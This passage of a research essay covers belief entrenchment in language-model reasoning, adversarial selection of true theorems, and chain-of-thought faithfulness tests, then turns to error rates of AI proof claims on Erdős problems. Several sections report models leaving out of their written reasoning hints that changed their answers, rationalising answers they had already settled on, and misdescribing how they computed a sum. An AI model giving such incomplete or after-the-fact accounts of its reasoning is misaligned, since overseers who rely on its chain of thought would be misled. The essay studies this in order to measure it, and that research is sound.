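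The models reasoned in a chain of thought or in a debate between two copies. They were told to think critically, told to argue only for their existing belief, or given no special instructions. GPT-4o, as the judge, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

| Questions | Mean score, chain of thought | Positive scores, chain of thought | Positive scores, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
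| Forecasts | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, 51 had positive scores. The mean for paper review seems to use the scores' absolute values, since the mean is 0.057 if the three negative scores keep their signs. A score of 0.037 means that a belief 50 percentage points higher predicts a change about 2 points higher. This is a small effect for a single step, but ten steps with the same slope would widen the gaps between beliefs by about 44 per cent.

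On forecasts, telling the six models to argue only for their existing belief raised the score for five of them, as it should if it measures entrenchment. But all three negative scores came from paper review under the same instruction, where one would expect the most entrenchment. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six trained to reason at length before answering, was clearly the least entrenched.

He and colleagues also compared the size of the Martingale Score with accuracy. On forecasts, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The fitted Brier score was slightly better than that at a Martingale Score of zero and worse at 0.04. The researchers note that they did not show this link for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves inconsistent. Accuracy can't be measured for the contested opinions, which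 have no right answers.

The scores are harder to interpret because the judge is instructed to give its own estimate as an independent observer. They therefore describe how a reader's opinion changes, which may not match the model's confidence. The judge also receives all the steps at once. If later steps influence its ratings of earlier ones even slightly, each early rating will lean in the direction the belief later moves, which produces a positive slope without any entrenchment. Other judges, including two people, gave ratings similar to GPT-4o's, but they could all have been influenced in the same way.

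### Timid first guesses and stubborn reasoning

Even with perfect measurements, a positive score doesn't necessarily mean entrenchment. Suppose a model's first guess is 0.4 for half of the claims and 0.6 for the rest, and thinking lowers every 0.4 to 0.2 and raises every 0.6 to 0.8. The changes differ by 0.4 and the first guesses by 0.2, so the slope is 2, about twenty times the mean score for contested opinions. Whether the thinking helped depends on how many of the claims in each group are true.

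| | True when the first guess is 0.4 | True when the first guess is 0.6 | Slope | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid first guesses | 20% | 80% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Stubborn reasoning | 40% | 60% | 2 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the model's first guesses were too close to 0.5, and thinking corrected them. In the second row, the first guesses were perfectly calibrated, and thinking made the model overconfident.

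The score cannot distinguish these cases because it replaces the thinker's expectations with actual frequencies. Under the martingale property, the average change a thinker should expect, given its own credences, is zero. The average change over many real questions will also be zero if the thinker's first credences are calibrated and it updates correctly, but a slope can come from a failure of either condition. The timid model's beliefs move in a direction it could have learned to predict. That is a fault in its first guesses, and making the model think less would only preserve them.

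The simplest way to tell the two apart is to check outcomes. If claims with a first guess of 0.6 turn out true 80 per cent of the time, the guesses were timid. On this test, He and colleagues' forecasting results at least partly support their own interpretation, because if thinking had corrected timid guesses, the Brier scores would not be worse than 0.25. They also report that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, but they measured this by the plain distance between belief and outcome, which can reward overconfidence. In the stubborn row of the table, the average distance falls from 0.48 to 0.44 while the Brier score gets worse.

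When there are no outcomes to check against, researchers can vary the evidence. A stubborn model should respond less to an argument against its view than to an equally strong argument for it, while a timid model should respond equally to both. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models update on evidence that conflicts with their earlier beliefs, using logic problems where new information can overturn a conclusion. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B, which suggests that longer reasoning does not always entrench beliefs. A third method is to assign the first opinion at random and test whether the conclusion depends on it, as experiments with planted hints do.

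### Noisy measurements and overreaction

Errors in measuring the first belief push the slope down. If the judge happens to rate the first belief too high, an accurate second rating will look like a fall, and if it rates the first belief too low, like a rise. High ratings therefore tend to come before falls even when the real belief never changes. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, give the formula. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the measured slope approaches

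−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the errors)

If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of 0.1, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. Independent errors therefore cannot explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and may have lowered them. But errors that persist from one rating to the next largely cancel out of the change in belief, and a judge who rates a whole chain in one pass could easily make such errors.

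Akke and colleagues correct for the noise by using the belief measured one step earlier to estimate the slope. If errors are independent between steps, the error in that earlier measurement is unrelated to the errors in the two ratings that define the change. For a simulated rational reasoner, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

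They then applied the corrected score to five frontier models choosing laboratory experiments in fields such as protein design and catalysis. After each batch of results, a judge used the model's reasoning to estimate the probability the model assigned to each option being part of the best design. The slopes were negative at every step, and beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, so the models overreacted to new data, especially the first batch.

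The models in the two studies read different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict He and colleagues' finding. In He and colleagues' chain-of-thought tests, the models received no new evidence and read only their own arguments, while Akke and colleagues' models received noisy measurements from outside. Both results would follow if models give too much weight to whatever text has just entered their context. A model's own arguments tend to support what it already believes, so this tendency would look like entrenchment when the model reads them and like overreaction when it reads noisy data. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

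A model's beliefs can also drift when it has no arguments or data to respond to. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row without reasoning, seeing its previous answers each time. They read the probabilities directly from the model, without a judge. The model had drawn those answers from its own probabilities, so the average probabilities should have stayed constant. Instead they drifted for about the first five answers, violating the martingale property, and then settled. Showing the model five independently drawn answers beforehand removed most of the drift.

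### True statements that mislead

A reasoner chooses which lemmas to try and which considerations to write down. The discussion so far has left out this choice, which can mislead even when every step is valid.

Suppose a bettor has a credence of 0.5 that a remote digit of π is even. A friend has a list of ten large numbers and has checked that they are all prime. The bettor hasn't checked them, and gives each a 0.5 chance of being prime, independent of the digit and the other numbers. The friend says, "Either the digit is odd or the first number is prime," which is true because the first number is prime. Before hearing this, the bettor considered all four combinations of an even or odd digit and a prime or non-prime first number equally likely. The statement rules out only an even digit with a non-prime first number. Two of the three remaining combinations have an odd digit, so the bettor's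 credence in "even" falls to 1/3.

The friend makes the same statement about each of the other nine numbers. Each statement halves the odds on "even", so after all ten the odds are 1 to 1,024. But the friend knows nothing about the digit. If he had said only that all ten numbers were prime, the bettor's credence in "even" would rightly have stayed at 0.5.

Abram Demski, a researcher in the group that developed logical induction, shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone can do this to a very wide range of reasoners. The theorem covers any reasoner that respects propositional logic, has credences that a program can compute, gives no theorem of arithmetic a credence of 0, and conditionalizes on each theorem it sees. Let a be any claim in which the reasoner's credence is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof has three steps:

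- No program can separate all the provable sentences of arithmetic from all the refutable ones. The reasoner's credences given a would do so if they were above 1/2 for every theorem and at or below 1/2 for every refutable sentence. So there must be a theorem t with P(t | a) no higher than 1/2. (If the failure is a refutable sentence with a credence above 1/2, its negation serves as t.)
- Since t is a theorem, "a implies t" is one too, because anything implies a truth.
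- Learning "a implies t" removes the worlds where a is true and t is false. That is at least half the weight of a, while the worlds where a is false keep all their weight. The odds on a therefore fall by at least half.

Repeating the trick drives the credence in a as close to 0 as the selector likes. Theorems of the form "c implies a", where c is a refutable sentence that the reasoner finds plausible, drive it towards 1. A selector who never says anything false can keep the credence in an undecidable sentence moving up and down forever by alternating the two. The selector can also manipulate the reasoner's credence in claims it will eventually settle, and that credence can be badly wrong until then. In a follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski argues that steering credences this way is fairly easy, since the selector does not have to halve the odds each time.

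Demski gives a real example of the first kind of update. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls the same size as the original (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Learning this may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. But someone who collected only strange consequences of the axiom, and none of denying it, would end up doubting it too much.

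The mathematician's updates all obey the martingale property, meaning that before each theorem they expect no change in their credences on average. Their credences allow for the chance of learning something that points the other way, but the selector knows that no such theorem is coming. Demski worries less about hostile selectors than about reasoners who mislead themselves by their choice of what to prove next. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) attributes the swings more fundamentally to the reasoner's lack of an entirely correct hypothesis. No computable set of credences agrees with all the consequences of arithmetic, so every hypothesis the reasoner has is at least partly wrong, and its beliefs may never settle on one.

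### Updating on how the evidence was chosen

Filtered evidence is evidence that someone has selected before passing it on, and the usual remedy is to update on the fact that they passed it on. The Monty Hall problem is the standard example. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat behind one of the other doors, opens door 3. Updating only on "there is a goat behind door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 a credence of 1/2 each. But the host was certain to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, and had only an even chance of opening it if the car was behind door 1. Updating on his choice therefore gives door 2 a credence of 2/3.

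The same remedy works for the π bettor. If the friend's method is to find a prime and put "either the digit is odd or" in front of it, he would make the same statement whether the digit was odd or even, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the bettor's credence should not change.

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains how Sam Eisenstat built this idea into a reasoner's starting credences. The reasoner assumes that sentences are drawn one at a time from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence a nonzero probability, skipping any that contradict earlier ones in propositional logic. When someone proves a sentence, the reasoner updates on that sentence having been drawn next. While a claim remains open, it could be drawn next, so the reasoner's credence in it cannot fall below the probability of that draw. The credences also converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences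 eventually appear, not on their order.

This protection is weak for most claims. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that, for any given probability, only finitely many sentences can have a higher chance of coming next, so a selector can still push the credence in almost all the others very close to 0 or 1. The reasoner also never learns that someone is choosing what it sees, so even after a long run of theorems that favor one side, it still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw.

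A cleverer reasoner would try to work out the selector's method. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that this quickly becomes impossible in general. The argument concerns a listener who believes whatever an honest speaker says and gives some credence to the hypothesis that the speaker is working through all the theorems of arithmetic. After hearing enough theorems, the listener could give this hypothesis a credence above 1/2. The listener would then have to give every theorem a credence above 1/2, including those the speaker has not reached, and every refutable sentence a credence below 1/2. Those credences would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. So the listener must give up the hypothesis, trust in the speaker, a minimal consistency between a sentence and its negation, or credences that a program can compute.

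Demski presents this as a proof sketch and calls the result a theorem or conjecture. Even if it holds, people can still solve the Monty Hall problem and see through the friend's trick, and Demski grants that the usual remedy remains compelling in practice. The difficulty arises when a reasoner can easily predict the speaker's next statement but cannot easily work out everything the speaker will eventually say. Garrabrant and colleagues' market avoids steering in another way, because its prices do not change by conditionalization.

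### Motivated reasoning in chains of thought

A model that writes a chain of thought also reads it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the effect an early opinion can have on which reasons the model writes down, which is a case of filtered evidence, from the effect it can have on which answer the model draws from them.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) supplied the early opinion themselves, as a hint. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions without a hint and with one, using a separate prompt to hint at each option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag marking one option as correct. They call an answer motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was there, aligned if it chose that option either way, and resistant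 if it kept its original answer despite the hint. The models rarely switched to a third option, so the hint itself, and not just the change in wording, seems to have caused most of the motivated answers.

Models gave motivated answers most often when asked to explain an answer they had apparently already given, and least often with the tag. Following a hint can be rational, since an expert's opinion is evidence. But in the cases Mirtaheri and Belkin analyzed, the models gave other reasons for their answers in the chain of thought and did not mention the hint. If a model counts both the hint and arguments it wrote because of the hint, it counts the same evidence twice.

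The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise motivated answers. Before the model began its reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated answers from the others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. They distinguished motivated answers from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the finished chain of reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. In one test on Qwen-3-8B, a probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was almost perfect at the start of the chain, hardly better than chance in the middle, and 95 per cent near the end.

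*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found similar signs in reasoning models deciding whether to use a tool. A probe could often detect the decision before the reasoning began. Altering the internal activity that represented the decision changed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) mainly studied models without special training in reasoning, but also tried its methods on one reasoning model, with mixed results. Probes had some success at predicting that model's final answer, but altering the activity rarely changed the answer.

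A good reasoner will often have the right answer to an easy question in mind before checking it, and a probe could detect that too, so an early opinion is not a fault in itself. It is a problem if the check would have come out the same way for a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in its first answer, and always manages to write a supporting argument if the answer is right. If it could do so for only 10 per cent of wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 10, and writing one should raise its credence to 0.94. If it could do so for 80 per cent, the ratio is 1.25, and its credence should rise only to 0.65.

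How easily a model can argue for a wrong answer probably depends on the subject. Mirtaheri and Belkin's models resisted hints most often on algebra problems, where it is hard to construct a plausible chain of steps to a wrong answer. The models gave motivated answers far more often on common-sense questions, where almost any option can be made to sound reasonable.

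## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could often detect a motivated answer before the model had written any reasoning. When a model settles on an answer that early, the text that follows may justify the answer without having produced it. A chain of thought also sometimes leads a model to its answer through steps that do not support it.

An example of the first case is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, added 36 and 59. Researchers traced its internal activity and found that it got the answer partly from a memorised pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60. But when they asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where the text leaves out how the model actually got the answer.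 The schoolbook method does give 95, so the description justifies the answer well, even though it is wrong about where the answer came from.

### Faithfulness and validity

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break it down into four conditions:

- Relevance: changing a step would affect the answer.
- Dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
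- Completeness: the text mentions every important cause of the answer.
- Soundness: the steps meet the normal standards of good reasoning.

They call the four conditions jointly necessary, but also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second view is better because an accurate record of bad reasoning has to include its mistakes. Faithfulness therefore should not require validity, which is whether the steps support the conclusion.

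The validity of reasoning is hard to measure when it is written in ordinary prose. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on valid solutions only. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 58.0 per cent of the answers were right, but 31.6 per cent of those right answers followed an invalid derivation. More than half of the invalid derivations contained no error of arithmetic or form, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. If valid derivations almost always led to the right answer, invalid ones must have done so about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for always answering zero.

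Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on lightly scrambled solutions. These models never wrote a valid derivation, yet they got 60.1 per cent of the hardest problems right. With heavier scrambling in training, accuracy fell to 27.8 per cent, so the text apparently helped the models even when its reasoning was invalid.

### Cutting the chain short

The simplest test of faithfulness cuts the written reasoning short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains of thought after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at each cut. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half of the reasoning probably did not produce it.

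In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied this test to three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They kept only chains that had clearly helped, dropping every question that the model could answer correctly without one. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. Depending on the set of questions, that sentence came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the chain for Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Much of the later text was rechecking and expressions of doubt.

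Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. But a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, even if it would have changed a wrong one. Their follow-up suggests that the later text can matter. They altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on competition mathematics and asked for the answer again. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs, but when they altered half, it stayed the same in only 72 per cent. Making the same changes before the jump had a larger effect, leaving the answer unchanged in 61 and 27 per cent of runs respectively.

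A model may also give one answer when its chain is stopped at some point and a different answer when it is stopped later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures both whether the model can give the right answer at a stopping point and whether it still gives that answer at every later one.

### Altering a step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in three or more steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7 or by inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. A wrong final answer suggests that the model relied on the altered step. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a model without special training in reasoning.

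| Questions | Right before any alteration (%) | Wrong after a step was altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

Jia and Mu had used numerical alterations for the school problems and verbal ones for the other problems, so they also tested the reverse. Verbal alterations spoiled only 6.5 per cent of answers on the school problems, while numerical ones spoiled 64.5 per cent on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The difficulty of the problems therefore mattered much more than the kind of alteration.

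When the model still gets the right answer, the test is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have noticed the mistake in the altered step and corrected it. Jia and Mu asked another model to distinguish these two possibilities. It classified between 4.0 and 89.2 per cent of these right answers as cases of ignoring the text, depending on how they worded the instructions.

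We also don't always want a model's answer to follow its written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* cites the blogger nostalgebraist's point that if a model already knows the answer and then makes a mistake in its reasoning, we would still want the right answer. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that wrongly gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. The final perimeter is correct, but someone following the written steps would get a different one.

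### Planting a hint

In the third test, researchers introduce a known cause and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. As in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, they compare a model's answers with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If the hint changes the answer, a complete chain of thought should mention it.

The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which used six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study's main result was that when a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length is not evidence that it discloses the hint.

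Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer and changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs. The chain acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these runs for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The rate was 79.4 per cent when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent when it was a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

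These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice Chen and colleagues', perhaps because his hints were more explicit and his criteria for acknowledgement broader. A second way of classifying the same chains raised the figure for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. The percentages also depend on which text is examined. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final responses.

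In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that leaving out a hint makes a chain of thought incomplete but doesn't make the rest of it false. They took chains that a model had written under the influence of a hint without mentioning it, and put them after the original question with the hint removed. The chains still made the hinted answer more likely. The text was therefore one of the causes of the answer, even though it left out the hint behind its arguments.

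They also found that a model that omits a hint once may mention it on another try. When given a professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90 per cent of questions. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of its attempts would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. A reader usually sees just one attempt, so the hint could still be missing from most of the reasoning that readers see.

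### Reading the answer from internal activity

Probes can look for the answer in the model's internal activity before the text states it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes the simplest form, which uses the activity at the last token before the reasoning begins. The researchers average this activity over questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and they predict the answer to a new question by checking whether its activity lies toward "yes" or "no" along that direction.

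*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its chain: a probe, cutting the chain short, and a second model that read only the text. On MMLU, the probe could usually identify DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start of the chain, long before the second model could. For one question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90 per cent from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

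On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, the probe and the reader improved in accuracy together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between their rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two benchmarks differed less, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

The stated reasons can be true even when the gap is large, since a teacher who knows the answer but explains the reasons first would produce the same gap. Some of the doubts in the written reasoning also seem to be real, because backtracking, second thoughts and sudden realisations were less than half as frequent, per step, in chains where the probe was highly confident throughout.

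Researchers using probes can also mistake an option the model is only considering for its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6 per cent of the time, but a probe trained to find the final answer was right only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the 18.6 per cent expected by chance. When they tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with a different kind of probe, it read the final answer better than the next option. Evidence from an answer probe is therefore more convincing if researchers also test whether the probe is just picking up the next word. A probe may also fail to find the answer because it was applied in the wrong place.

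### Easy and hard questions

Results from Jia and Mu and from Boppana and colleagues suggest that the text matters more on hard questions, probably because a model has little need for written steps when it can find the answer without them. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues likewise found in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models worked out multi-step arithmetic as they wrote.

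Hints can be easy or hard too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that three hints copied from earlier tests were so simple that every model it tried could use them without writing anything down. METR therefore wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty, some of which could be decoded only by doing a calculation or solving a riddle. It attached them to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a hint, so a right answer almost certainly came from the hint.

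Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown how it decoded the clue nor mentioned using one. The prompt had pushed the models to use the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often, but the difference from the results with simple clues is still large.

Whether the written reasoning produces the answer depends on the model as well as the difficulty of the problem. Scalena and colleagues found that the point where the answer became fixed depended mainly on the family of models. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that on analytical and common-sense problems, models trained on the outputs of other reasoning models relied heavily on their chain of thought, while reasoning models trained in other ways often used theirs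 to justify an answer they already had.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, with different arguments each time. According to a summary from the research programme MATS, the rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. This method catches only conflicting answers, so it would miss a model that settled on the right answer to both questions in advance and then made up its reasons.

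### What caused a conclusion and what justifies it

If a model would have written the same text whether or not its conclusion was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the text is not evidence for the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 went through the options for "New World Order" three times, and this text probably comes close to that case. A reader who already knew the answer and the model's initial confidence would have learned almost nothing from it.

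The ratio can differ from 1 even if the answer was settled before the reasoning was written, since a supporting argument may be harder to write for a wrong answer than for a right one, as seems to be the case in algebra. The ratio can also be low when the written reasoning did produce the answer, because a model can follow a bad argument as readily as a good one.

Checking the argument gives a reader much better evidence than knowing only that the model wrote one. Suppose a model can write a proof that passes a check for 30 per cent of true statements, and the check wrongly passes a proof for one false statement in 1,000. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.3/0.001 = 300, which raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.997. This calculation does not depend on whether the model found the proof first or guessed the answer and then looked for a proof. Similarly, anyone can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95 by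 carrying the one, although Claude 3.5 Haiku did not get the answer that way.

Suppose that a model forecasts that a parliament will pass a bill by June, and gives its reasons. If it could write an equally persuasive case for 95 per cent of its correct forecasts and 90 per cent of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and reading such a case raises a credence of 0.5 that the forecast is correct only to 0.51. A reader can look up the facts in the text, such as the size of the government's majority, and may learn something from them after allowing for how the model selected them. But no procedure can check whether the model gave each fact the right weight. The outcome is also weak evidence about a single forecast, because the bill's passage is only 1.4 times as probable on a forecast of 0.7 as on one of 0.5. Confidence in a forecast therefore has to come largely from the forecaster's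 track record.

Faithfulness matters more for forecasts than for proofs, because the reader needs to know what the forecast depends on. Suppose a model forecasts whether a bill will pass, and its written reasoning gives the government a majority of 12, but the reader discovers that the majority is really 2. If the model based its forecast on the majority, the reader should trust the forecast less. If the model relied on how often such bills pass and added the majority afterwards, the forecast may be just as good. Researchers can test which figure mattered by correcting the majority and asking for the forecast again. In a proof, an error in a necessary step removes the support for the conclusion, whatever the model relied on.

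A hidden cause can also make a forecast look like independent support when it is not. If the reader said in the question that the bill was sure to pass, the model may be repeating the reader's opinion and adding reasons for it, and this may not be apparent from the text. In Young's tests, when a professor's supposed opinion changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged that influence in its chain of thought only 53.9 per cent of the time.

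## What a reader can infer from a model's conclusion

For a reader who has not done the deduction, a model's conclusion is an observation like any other, even in mathematics. If a model outputs a claim to have proved a conjecture, the reader can judge how likely the conjecture is to be true only with a starting credence in it and estimates of how often the model outputs such claims for true conjectures and for false ones.

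Suppose a reader initially gives a conjecture a 5 per cent chance of being true, and the model outputs a claim of proof for 90 per cent of true conjectures and 20 per cent of false ones. Out of 1,000 such conjectures, 50 are true, and the model outputs a claim of proof for 45 of them and for 190 of the 950 false ones. Only 45 of these 235 claims concern true conjectures, so a claim of proof should raise the reader's credence to about 19 per cent.

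A model that announced every true conjecture would do only slightly better, at 21 per cent. Making fewer false announcements helps much more, as the table shows for a model that still announces 90 per cent of true conjectures.

| Chance of announcing a false conjecture | Credence after an announcement, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 82% |
| 2% | 70% | 98% |
| 0.25% | 95% | 99.7% |

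A reader who updates on a model's conclusion relies on the model's track record, which may not include problems like the new one. They could also follow the derivation themselves, but they may overlook a mistake. If they have a proof checker verify it, the checker may verify a statement that nobody meant to prove.

### How many proposed solutions survive review

To estimate a model's error rates, experts have to grade everything it puts forward. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025 the team gave Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, all 700 Erdős problems that a public database then listed as open. Aletheia checks its own solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and 212 passed. Mathematicians graded these and set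 12 aside as ambiguous.

| Grade | Solutions | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a different problem from the one Erdős intended | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The figures also limit how informative Aletheia's approval was. Excluding the ambiguous cases leaves 688 problems. Aletheia correctly solved at least 63 of them, so it failed on at most 625, and it approved a flawed solution on 137 of those. Its false approval rate was therefore at least 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent in the example above. Even if it approved every correct solution, the likelihood ratio of its approval was at most 4.6.

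Five of the 13 good solutions were already in print, and Aletheia had found them there. Three more repeated published work that it had apparently not copied. The other five seemed new, though three of them solved only part of a problem. Nine had seemed new before the team finished searching the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey from November, puts the number of open problems Aletheia solved on its own at four. Feng and colleagues found the literature search harder than checking the mathematics. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one "open" problem, and its authors seemed unaware that they had answered a question of Erdős's. So the fact that a model has solved an open problem doesn't show that experts had tried hard to solve it.

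Track records go out of date quickly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that by August an AI model had produced its first historically significant proof, also of an Erdős problem, and OpenAI had announced ten more advances by its model Astra. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with code for Lean, a widely used proof checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that by mid-November three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error. That is under 1 per cent, compared with Aletheia's 68.5 per cent. The comparison favours the newer system, though, because few of the 400 can have been graded as thoroughly, and OpenAI chose which papers to release.

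A model's record on easier problems may also be a poor guide to how it does on harder ones. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and counted only solutions that Lean accepted. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent. A reader should initially think it unlikely that a given attempt at such a problem has succeeded, however strong the model.

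A system's record of correct answers can support a new answer that comes without a proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) observes that AI systems are getting better at guessing the answers to very complex mathematical questions, and argues that mathematicians will need standard ways to cite these guesses. A useful citation would include how often the system had guessed correctly on similar questions.

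### When readers see only the successes

Feng and colleagues stressed their failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They object that people who argue that AI speeds up science often present only the cases where it did, leaving out the hours experts spend checking flawed solutions and checking whether the problems had already been solved.

Selective reporting can make an announcement nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a developer runs the model from the first example ten times on the same conjecture, with independent errors, and announces a proof if any run produces one. If the conjecture is true, an announcement is practically certain. If it is false, the chance of an announcement is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.12, so the announcement should raise a credence of 5 per cent only to 5.6 per cent. A reader who doesn't know about the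 other nine runs will raise it to 19 per cent.

A reader who knows the number of runs can correct for this. It is harder to correct for uncounted attempts, such as those by other users who failed to solve the same problem and never mentioned it. Adamczewski and Bloom's test avoids this difficulty by fixing the problems and the budget in advance.

### When several runs agree

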